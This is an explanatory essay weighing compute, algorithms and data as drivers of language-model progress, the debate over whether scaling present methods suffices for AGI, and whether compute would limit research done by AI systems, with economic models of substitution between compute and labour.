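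Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, that rate is equivalent to as much as 22,000 times more compute. The compute actually used in training runs grew about a million-fold over the same years, so on a logarithmic scale it supplied roughly three fifths of the combined gain.

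They also used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide up the improvement from one model to another. For particular pairs of models, they attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to scale and 5% to 40% to algorithms. In the invented example in the first section, output rose by 55, but the losses from removing the growth in compute, ideas and data added up to 140. Shapley values avoid this double counting by adding the three inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds. In the example, compute accounts for 26 of the 55 units, ideas for 16 and data for 13, or 47%, 29% and 24%. These shares conveniently add up to 100%, but the averaging is only a convention.

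The estimates range from 5% to 40% largely because they compare different pairs of models. Better methods account for about 41% of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM, but only 5% of the improvement between an early transformer and GPT-2 a year later. Ho and colleagues attribute the smaller share in later years mainly to the rapid growth in spending on compute, since they found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress. For computer vision, they cite an earlier study by Erdil and Besiroglu that used a similar method but attributed 25% to 70% of the gains to algorithms, 30% to 55% to compute and 10% to 30% to data.

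Both the measurements and the surveys indicate that compute contributed the most to progress in language models. ESPAI's question may understate that contribution because it covers only the price of hardware. On a logarithmic scale, a 20-fold fall in price would explain about a fifth of a million-fold increase in compute. Most of the rest would have to come from bigger budgets, which ESPAI respondents had to consider under "funding".

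### Why ideas and compute are hard to separate

The equation assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. But some companies have better algorithms and data than others, and if those companies also have more compute, a statistical analysis can attribute the effect of one advantage to the other. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. Anson Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter post reviewing the evidence.

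The equation also assumes that a better method saves everyone about the same proportion of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes advances that help even at small scales from "compute-dependent" ones, which help little until a developer has a lot of compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by training LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. If the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match what the old method achieves with compute C, then f(C) is the efficiency gain. Suppose the old method's error falls with compute as C to the power −α and the new method's as C to the power −β. Setting the two errors equal gives

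$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

The gain is a fixed multiple when the two powers are equal, but it keeps growing as developers add compute when the new method improves faster (β is larger than α). For the transformer, the gain was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute of a notable model in 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold.

Most other inventions the team tested each saved less than half of the compute, and the savings didn't fully combine. Multiplying the separate gains from all the changes, including the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, but training a model with all of them gave a 7.9-fold gain.

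The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so both the idea and the compute deserve credit for it. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer accounted for about a fifth of all algorithmic gains, using an equation in which its advantage barely changes with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* allows the advantage to grow with scale and puts the transformer's share at 72%.

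Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how a single invention whose advantage grows with compute can look like a steady supply of new ideas. An analyst who compares each year's models with an old LSTM sees efficiency rise every year and may conclude that researchers keep inventing things, when developers are mostly running one invention on more compute. In one series of models that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers, efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

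Those results come from models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 require extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute, which Ho calls heroic in a newsletter post. When the researchers varied the difference between the LSTM's and transformer's slopes by 25% in either direction, the transformer and the better rule for dividing a compute budget still accounted for most of the gains. But nobody has repeated the comparison near the scale of a frontier model, and better tuning might improve the results for large LSTMs.

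### The missing line for data

Survey respondents could credit data separately, and almost half of CSET's respondents strongly credited it for progress over the past decade. The measurements above don't isolate data's contribution. Ho and colleagues count a larger dataset as scale and a cleaner one as better algorithms, and the experiments with LSTMs and transformers didn't compare datasets.

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gains credited to better algorithms came from better data. Developers once trained on raw web text and now use heavily processed text, much of it synthetic. An Epoch AI newsletter post calls the argument fairly persuasive and adds the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.

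Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of data and methods separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of text and a published recipe for building and training a model. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching to the newer recipes was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the combined gain. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so better data helped old recipes about as much as new ones.

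Patel and Han's study and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* can both be right, even though they seem to conflict. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* leaves out data, and its largest invention is the transformer, which Patel and Han's comparison excludes because it starts in 2019, when the transformer was already in use.

Patel and Han also warn against concluding that methods mattered little. Large training runs tend to break down in ways that small ones don't, and much of the research on methods went into preventing that. This work lets researchers use more compute but doesn't reduce how much they need, so it doesn't show up in measures of efficiency. They also suspect that carefully filtering the training text helps small models more than large ones, because a large model has capacity to spare for mediocre text.

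Estimates of the overall rate of improvement vary enormously. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three that agree closely, with halving times of between six and eight months. One is from Ho and colleagues, and another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The third comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracked the cost of running models at a given level of performance and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The agreement between the three is weak evidence, because they measure different things and other estimates are far from theirs. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, for example, bases its much faster estimate on the models that reach each level of capability with the least training compute.

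| Source | What it estimates | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and text, small models | 1.6x |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Progress since the LSTM, extrapolated to large scale | 2.1x |
| Ho and colleagues | Next-word prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8x |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models, without hardware savings | 3x |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all stages of training | 10x (2x to 50x) |
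| MIRI | Training compute of the most efficient models | 16x to 60x |

All these figures concern language models, but the surveys asked about AI as a whole. The figures also combine gains from better data and better algorithms to different degrees. A respondent who credited data and one who credited algorithms may have been thinking of the same improvements.

Many of CSET's respondents expected algorithms to drive more of AI's progress as compute drove less. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that if the largest algorithmic gains appear only with more compute, slower growth in compute would slow those gains too.

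Recent experience partly supports the respondents. Ho notes in a newsletter post that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data is the more likely reason. Millidge sees signs that genuine algorithmic advances have started to contribute more, including new network designs, a new optimiser called Muon, and reinforcement learning that finally works on language models. But Millidge thinks even the success of reinforcement learning owes a lot to data, because it could work only once ordinary training had made models good enough to solve some of the problems by themselves.

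## Whether scaling present methods would be enough

"Compute is the bottleneck" is a claim about the next step, while "scaling is enough" is a claim about a destination, so a researcher can accept the first and reject the second. Let f(C, D, M) be the ability a developer gets from compute C, data D and methods M. Let M₀ be the methods in use today and G some goal. Scaling is enough for that goal if

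$$f(C, D, M_0) \ge G \quad \text{for some attainable } C \text{ and } D$$

In the invented example from the first section, output equals the scarcest of compute, data and ideas. If those are at 40, 60 and 80, compute is the bottleneck, but scaling compute and data can't raise output to a goal of 90 because ideas limit it to 80. If they are at 100, 60 and 80, data is the bottleneck instead, and scaling can reach a goal of 75 because only data has to grow.

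Whether scaling present methods would be enough depends heavily on what counts as "attainable". If a model's error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Such a method would keep improving as compute grows, but reaching the goal could be far too expensive.

It is also hard to tell which abilities a model will have at a given level of error. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak hypothesis, that error falls as a power of compute, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. Experiments can check the weak version, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can refute the strong one because it doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when. People who think scaling is enough for human-level AI need something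 like the strong version, while the curves in research papers mostly support the weak one.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks that more compute helps but isn't enough. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that having much more compute helps in building the best system, especially when all the competitors use the same approach. But he did not believe that 100 times the scale would transform everything.

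### The Bitter Lesson

People who favour scale often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then flattens out, and the breakthrough comes from someone who applied more computation to a simpler method. The lesson is bitter for researchers who spent years on the approach they preferred.

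Sutton's first premise is that general methods using more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. Wikipedia's article *Bitter lesson* cites two later studies that fit the pattern. One reviewed 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference. The other found that general techniques for stabilising training improved reinforcement learning programs more than techniques designed specially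 for them.

The main objection is that these cases may not represent the problems that remain. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods with more compute keep winning but asks which problems this holds for. Chess and Go are unusually convenient because a program can play itself millions of times and always find out who won, whereas nobody can run a school or a drug trial that way. Sutton's list also omits the general, compute-intensive methods that failed, so it doesn't show how often such methods succeed.

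The second premise is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so it is a mistake for researchers to plan around today's computers. Falling prices explain only part of the recent growth in compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts the doubling time of compute in the largest training runs since 2010 at about six months, much faster than hardware prices have fallen. Developers made up most of the difference by spending more, and budgets can't grow at that pace for long. Cheaper computing doesn't necessarily bring more data either, and Sutskever called the supply for pre-training "very clearly finite". Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* forecast of 125-fold growth by 2030 suggests that this premise is fairly safe for the next few years, though much less so after that.

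The third premise is that built-in human knowledge eventually stops helping, but the winning systems still contain some. Sutton mentions that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image. This builds in the assumption that a cat in the left corner looks like a cat in the right corner. Sutton would presumably accept this because it is so general, but then the lesson is to build in less knowledge, and how much less is a matter of judgement.

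Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that current models carry "anthropogenic debt": people supply the well-structured problems, the architecture and the training data, which leaves the model only simple computations to perform. This describes well how developers prepare a model, but it understates what the finished model can do with a problem that nobody had structured for it.

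Large language models also fit the third premise awkwardly because they learn from web text, which is largely a record of what people have discovered. Sutton wanted programs that could make discoveries themselves, not programs with human discoveries built in. A reader can therefore take the essay as support for training language models on ever more text, because the method is general and uses a lot of compute, or as a warning against it.

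Sutskever argues in his interview that evolution has probably given people a lot of built-in help with vision and movement, which their ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. It can't have done the same for mathematics or programming, yet people learn those from far fewer examples than models need. He concludes that people simply have better learning methods. If so, Sutton is right to look for general learning methods, but the field hasn't found all the ones it needs.

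Sutton's argument therefore doesn't show that *present* methods would be enough, even if all three premises are true, because somebody has to invent the general method. Sutton more or less concedes this when discussing speech recognition, where progress came when computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's error to its compute and data. The curves quantify the Bitter Lesson, but they are steeper for better network designs and training algorithms, as in the comparison of LSTMs with transformers.

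The Bitter Lesson was right about Go, since the winning method was general and used huge amounts of computation. But simply scaling up deep search, the general method that had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, would have been a poor approach. The successful Go programs also learned, by playing against themselves, to judge how promising a position was. The 1997 chess program had relied little on learning.

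### The AAAI survey

The figure people quote most often against scaling comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society founded long before neural networks dominated the field. It published a report on 17 topics by a panel of 24 experienced researchers, along with a survey of the society's wider community (AAAI, 2025). Of the survey's 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. By region, 53% were from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe.

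Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means a system that matches or surpasses human cognition.

Journalists narrowed the question when they paraphrased it. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* referred to scaling large language models, and TechSpot referred to adding computing power and data to current models. The original phrase, "current AI approaches", is broader than either and could include robots that learn by trial and error, or programs that combine a language model with a formal proof checker. A respondent who thought language models were a dead end but had high hopes for one of these other approaches might have answered differently if the question had used Live Science's words.

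The 76% probably doesn't represent all 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% answered those for the chapter on public perceptions of AI, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a body such as a robot's. If the share for AGI was in the same range, the 76% rests on roughly 150 to 260 answers. Chance could then shift it by five to seven percentage points, which would still leave a large majority. Self-selection matters more, since people with strong feelings about AGI had the most reason to pick that topic.

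The respondents' research interests also matter. Many AAAI members work on symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit facts and rules. Asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques would be needed to reach human-level reasoning, 61.8% of respondents said at least half and 24.8% said at least three quarters. It isn't clear whether half would refer to the code, the computing time or the credit for the result. But the answers suggest that many respondents were already committed to a different kind of AI when they were asked about scaling. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* interprets the answers as a call for substantial use of the older methods alongside neural networks.

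Other answers suggest a less drastic change. Among respondents who answered the questions on factual accuracy, 73% thought research on new neural network architectures was important or very important for improving it, slightly more than said the same of external fact-checking tools. The 76% could include both people who want better neural networks and people who want a return to logic, who would fund very different research.

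Some of the sceptics' reasons are specific enough to check. According to The Decoder, the report's researchers noted that current systems struggle with long-term planning, can't learn continuously and lack people's structured memory of past episodes. The chapter on embodied AI adds that text leaves out much of the common sense its readers already have, and that a passive observer mostly learns which things occur together, while an agent that acts can test what causes what. Yet the chapter identifies no intrinsic obstacle to building embodied agents with human-level performance, and says that some or most of the building blocks might already exist.

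The survey covered only whether AAAI members thought scaling current approaches would be enough, so it doesn't show that they thought compute was unimportant or AGI was far away. A respondent who expected a decisive new idea within two years would also have called scaling current approaches unlikely to work. The result agrees with a 2022 survey in which only 17% of natural language processing researchers thought scaling would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field.

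### Named researchers for and against

The case for scale rests on its predictability and good record. In late 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company was founded on the belief that "deep learning works and it gets better with scale", which he called almost religious until the scaling results arrived. OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?* quotes the remark to criticise it, but scaling does have a record of success. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many readers dismissed GPT-3 in 2020 as an absurd waste of compute, because it was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 but only moderately better on benchmarks, though few still thought so two years later.

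A manager can decide to scale without having a theory of intelligence. Sutskever, who no longer believes in scaling alone, explained that it appeals to companies because they know they will get something if they buy more compute and data for a recipe that works, while asking their researchers for new ideas may get them nothing. Pre-training also improved models at nearly everything at once, so a company didn't need to guess which skill would matter.

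Some pro-scaling statements contain too little detail to assess. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AGI "could come as early as 2026", according to Fortune (2025). A forecast like this is compatible with either view, since it doesn't specify how much of the remaining progress would come from more compute and how much from new methods.

Sutskever argues against relying on scale partly because the supply of text is limited, but mainly because models generalise poorly, meaning that they struggle to apply what they have learned to something new. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. In his view, models resemble the first student because companies train them on every contest problem they can find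 and then create more. This would explain how a model can do very well on a hard test but, when asked to fix a bug, alternate between two mistakes.

Sutskever also proposed using a "value function" to address a smaller problem. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades its answer, and it learns nothing until then. A value function estimates along the way how well things are going, much as a chess player knows that losing a piece was bad without finishing the game. But Sutskever thinks a model can do the same things without one, only more slowly. An idea like that reduces the training needed to reach a goal. Better generalisation would be different if, as Sutskever suspects, no practical amount of training can substitute for it.

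The rest of Sutskever's argument is historical. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says research is now returning "just with big computers". These labels are loose, since he had earlier told Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling". Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl (2024) quoted that remark in *Is AI progress slowing down?* and thought it premature to declare model scaling dead.

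Patel asked Sutskever how a company with less compute would recognise a good idea. AlexNet, the image recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, needed only two GPUs, and the transformer began on modest hardware. But people adopted the transformer because it kept working at larger scales. By public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that larger companies spread their compute over many projects and that SSI had enough to prove its ideas right. That may be true of an idea that makes a large difference in a small model, but Patel's objection is harder to answer for an idea whose advantage grows with compute, as the transformer's does.

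Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, goes further in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, arguing that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast because small recent models routinely beat much larger, older ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Dubach notes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. Hooker credits techniques that add little training compute, such as training a small model to imitate a large one or letting a model write out its reasoning.

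These comparisons show that methods improved a great deal, but they are weaker evidence against the importance of compute than they seem. Training a model with a twentieth of the parameters takes as much compute if it uses 20 times as much text. A small model that imitates a large one also benefits from the compute used to train the large one. And one direction Hooker recommends is using more compute when a model answers a question, which moves the compute from training to use.

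Hooker's stronger argument is that scaling laws reliably predict a model's error in pre-training but not how well it will do at a particular task, and that many abilities improve irregularly. Some of that irregularity comes from tests that give no credit for a near miss, as critics cited in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* have argued. Others reply that practical use usually depends on whether the answer is right. Either way, no one can tell from a scaling curve whether 100 times the compute would produce a competent surgeon.

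Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said more bluntly in early 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), as Fortune reported. Sutskever credits LeCun with a good illustration of why, which is that a teenager learns to drive after about ten hours of practice. He adds that the teenager has already spent years learning to see, and at five could probably recognise cars well enough to drive. The example is a fair argument that people learn more efficiently than present systems, but it doesn't show that an inefficient learner would fail with vastly more practice.

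Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that Stuart Russell, a member of the AAAI panel, called the vast investments in scaling "misplaced". A speaker quoted by the Computing Community Consortium (2025) argued more generally that in every science "the current paradigm always seems like the final one", because researchers concentrate on what it does well. History supports this, but it doesn't show whether a particular goal can be reached before the next paradigm arrives.

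Most of these people have something at stake. Fortune noted that predictions of imminent AGI help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in hardware spending. SSI has to persuade investors that a company with less hardware can win. TechCrunch describes Hooker's start-up, Adaption Labs, as taking a different approach from the large laboratories.

### Do reasoning models count as scaling?

Later developments are hard to use to judge the dispute because the most important one, the arrival of reasoning models, is hard to classify. These models, such as OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers make them by taking a pre-trained language model and using reinforcement learning to reward chains of reasoning that end in correct solutions.

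There is a good case for calling this scaling. OpenAI researchers told TechCrunch that they developed o1 because they thought it would scale well. The company published a chart, reproduced in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, captioned "o1 performance smoothly improves with both train-time and test-time compute". (Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering.) o1's successor, o3, used about ten times as much reinforcement learning. TechCrunch also reported that researchers at Meta and Periodic Labs spent more than $4 million studying how performance grows with reinforcement learning.

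It is just as reasonable to call o1 a new idea. For several years "scaling" had in practice meant pre-training larger models on more text, and someone had to find a way to make reinforcement learning work on top of that. Sutskever pointed out that o1's reasoning was not especially compute-heavy. He had heard that companies now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, but he hesitated to call even this scaling, and asked whether a company that finds a more productive use for its computers is scaling or "just using your resources".

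The answer depends on what "present methods" means. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) defined current methods as techniques already known, involving no "qualitatively new ideas", but acknowledged that this definition was imprecise. Many of the works it listed were about deep learning and reinforcement learning, the main methods combined in reasoning models. Whether combining them was qualitatively new is debatable.

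| What "present methods" covers | Does it include reasoning models? | How to read their success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training larger language models on more text | No | Progress needed another method |
| Techniques already known in 2019 | Mostly: the ingredients were known, the working combination was not | Mainly scaling, with some new ideas |
| Any general method that improves with compute | Yes | Scaling worked again |

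The third definition, which is close to Sutton's, is nearly useless for testing whether scaling is enough. If every new general method counts as scaling as soon as it works, no result could count against scaling. The first definition has the opposite fault when sceptics apply it strictly, because any change of recipe then counts as proof that scaling wasn't enough, however much compute the new recipe uses.

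Frontier models have improved greatly since the AAAI respondents answered, and developers still build them by pre-training neural networks on large amounts of data and then improving them with reinforcement learning. This is evidence against the expectation that these methods would soon stall. It doesn't show that larger training runs are enough by themselves, because better data and training methods also contributed, and Ho noted a year of progress without much growth in training compute.

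The goal is as loosely defined as the methods. In the 2025 interview, Patel said that models were already better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding, and asked whether they were also better at learning. Sutskever thought people still learned better. One common definition of AGI is a system that can do every job a person can. Sutskever prefers to aim for one that can learn to do every job, as a bright 15-year-old might. By that standard, a model that can pass medical exams but can't learn a new hospital's routines falls short, even though a person who has never studied medicine doesn't. Scaling present methods could plausibly achieve the first kind of AGI, or most of it, without the second.

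No poll appears to have repeated AAAI's question in 2026, so nobody knows how many respondents have changed their minds in the past year and a half. A repeat with the same wording would be hard to interpret, because "current AI approaches" now includes methods that were new or unproven when AAAI first asked. A clearer question would name a date and a task. For example, a survey could ask whether a developer using only methods published by March 2025, but with 100 times the compute, could build a system that learns an unfamiliar office job as quickly as a new employee.

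## Whether compute would limit research done by AI systems

AI systems already do part of the work of inventing better AI methods. Economists, forecasters and AI researchers disagree about what would happen if AI did all of it. Research labour would become almost unlimited, and better AI systems would help to build still better ones. Some expect a surge in progress, or "intelligence explosion". Others expect progress to stall, because researchers would still have to test ideas and the chips for testing them would be as scarce as before.

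Most of the argument is about a software-only version, in which the stock of chips stays fixed. A company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, but new chips take years of construction and manufacturing.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

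In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, including researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, see a coherent path to an explosion but say the evidence on compute is mixed. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) says it is unknown when bottlenecks would start to slow AI-driven research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which studies how governments could enforce a halt to such research, concludes that the severity of the compute bottleneck is "not publicly established".

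### How easily labour replaces compute

Economists usually frame the question with a formula for research output:

$$Y = \left[aK^{r} + (1-a)L^{r}\right]^{1/r}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

Y is research output, K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The number r determines the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When r approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a).

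Suppose a is 0.5 and compute and labour both start at 1, so output is 1. Compute then stays at 1 while AI systems multiply the labour.

| Elasticity σ | r | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | 2,550 | None |

At an elasticity of 0.5, multiplying labour by 100 raises output from 1 to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. Doubling labour again would add about half a percent, while doubling compute instead would raise output to 3.9. At an elasticity of 2, the same 100-fold increase in labour raises output to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

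Whether compute would limit AI research soon depends on how far the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1. People often treat 1 as the deciding threshold because any value below it implies a ceiling on research output. At an elasticity of 0.9, however, a lack of compute would stall research only after output had grown several hundredfold.

### One dataset, two answers

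Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for frontier companies. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

A is the current quality of algorithms, F is the output formula above and θ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for waste when many researchers work in parallel. Once AI can fully replace human researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows with A and in turn helps raise A further.

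If σ is above 1, the loop explodes when φ + λ exceeds 1, which earlier research found possible. If σ is below 1, F reaches its ceiling, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. But if φ exceeded 1, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They inferred σ from how companies responded to prices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using more than 1% more compute per employee, the elasticity is above 1. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, in 27 observations that each describe one company in one year. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and chip prices from rental rates. They had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always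 a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

With K measured as raw compute, the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which would make labour a very good substitute for compute. With K measured as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra AI researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

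The same records can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth, wages double, the largest training runs grow 100-fold, and compute takes a rising share of a company's budget. A unit of compute is now 20 times cheaper relative to a researcher's wage, and the company has shifted its spending towards compute, as one would expect if compute can replace people. But an experiment the size of a frontier run costs ten times as much as before, or five times as much relative to a researcher's wage. The company has spent a growing share of its budget on experiments even as they became more expensive, which suggests that its researchers couldn't do without them.

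Neither estimate is reliable. The raw-compute estimate uses better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the analysis shouldn't have changed the result, which it did completely. The frontier-experiment estimate depends heavily on the assumed one-third ratio, which makes the number of frontier experiments constant by construction. Training compute also appears on both sides of that regression, so the nearly perfect fit is little evidence that the estimate is right.

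The ratio probably changes over time. Development took about half of the compute for an earlier set of Olmo models and 82% for Olmo 3. This matters because a wrong ratio is harmless if it is wrong by the same factor every year, and a changing ratio makes a constant error unlikely.

Whitfill and Wu got similar results when they dropped the 2024 data or used only the DeepMind data. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but in one check, calculating compute prices differently cut the raw-compute estimate from above 1 to 0.89. Their data are not enough to distinguish 0.89 from 1.

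Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. CSET came close to this when it asked respondents what they would buy first with a doubled budget, but it did not ask how much progress the purchase would bring.

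### How large the experiments must be

Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ over whether experiments must grow along with frontier models. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and may get better at it.

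Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations gives some idea of how much compute such research needs. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which eight H100 chips at full speed could finish in under an hour and a half. In principle, the 1,024 chips that trained Olmo 3 could run 128 projects of that size at once, with eight chips each. About half of the innovations could each have been developed with the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

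The compute behind these innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute in the largest training runs grew about fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, the experiments grew a little over half as fast as the training runs, a rate between Whitfill and Wu's two assumptions. The comparison is rough because it covers only the published experiments behind successful ideas and measures the compute researchers used rather than what they needed. Barnett expects that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

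Confirming that an idea works is harder than finding it. Scher cites industry practitioners who say that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. A large number of AI systems doing research could therefore produce far more promising results than a company has the chips to check. Some innovations also need a lot of hardware to test, even when the tests take few calculations. ZeRO, a method for spreading the training of a large model across many chips, took a negligible number of operations to test, but its developers used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

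A further problem arises if the best algorithms help only at large scale, as the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM suggests. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Better algorithms make an AI system more capable only until its training compute becomes the limit. After that, they add nothing until the company can afford a larger training run. Until then, AI systems doing research could keep making discoveries that nobody had the chips to exploit.

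However, past algorithms may depend on scale because compute was growing quickly, which gave companies good reason to look for methods that would work well on next year's machines. If compute stopped growing, they could look for methods that work well on the machines they already had, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

### When human labour or data runs short

Factors other than compute for experiments could limit research done by AI systems. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) questions whether large numbers of AI systems can replace good human researchers. In the standard economic model of research, enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do.

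Human labour then sets a ceiling. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and L people do the rest, the most research they can produce with unlimited AI labour is

$$L(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Tadepalli sets σ, which measures how easily one research task can replace another, at 0.61. When AI can do half of the tasks, output is at most about six times what people could produce alone, and when it can do 90%, at most about 370 times. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks.

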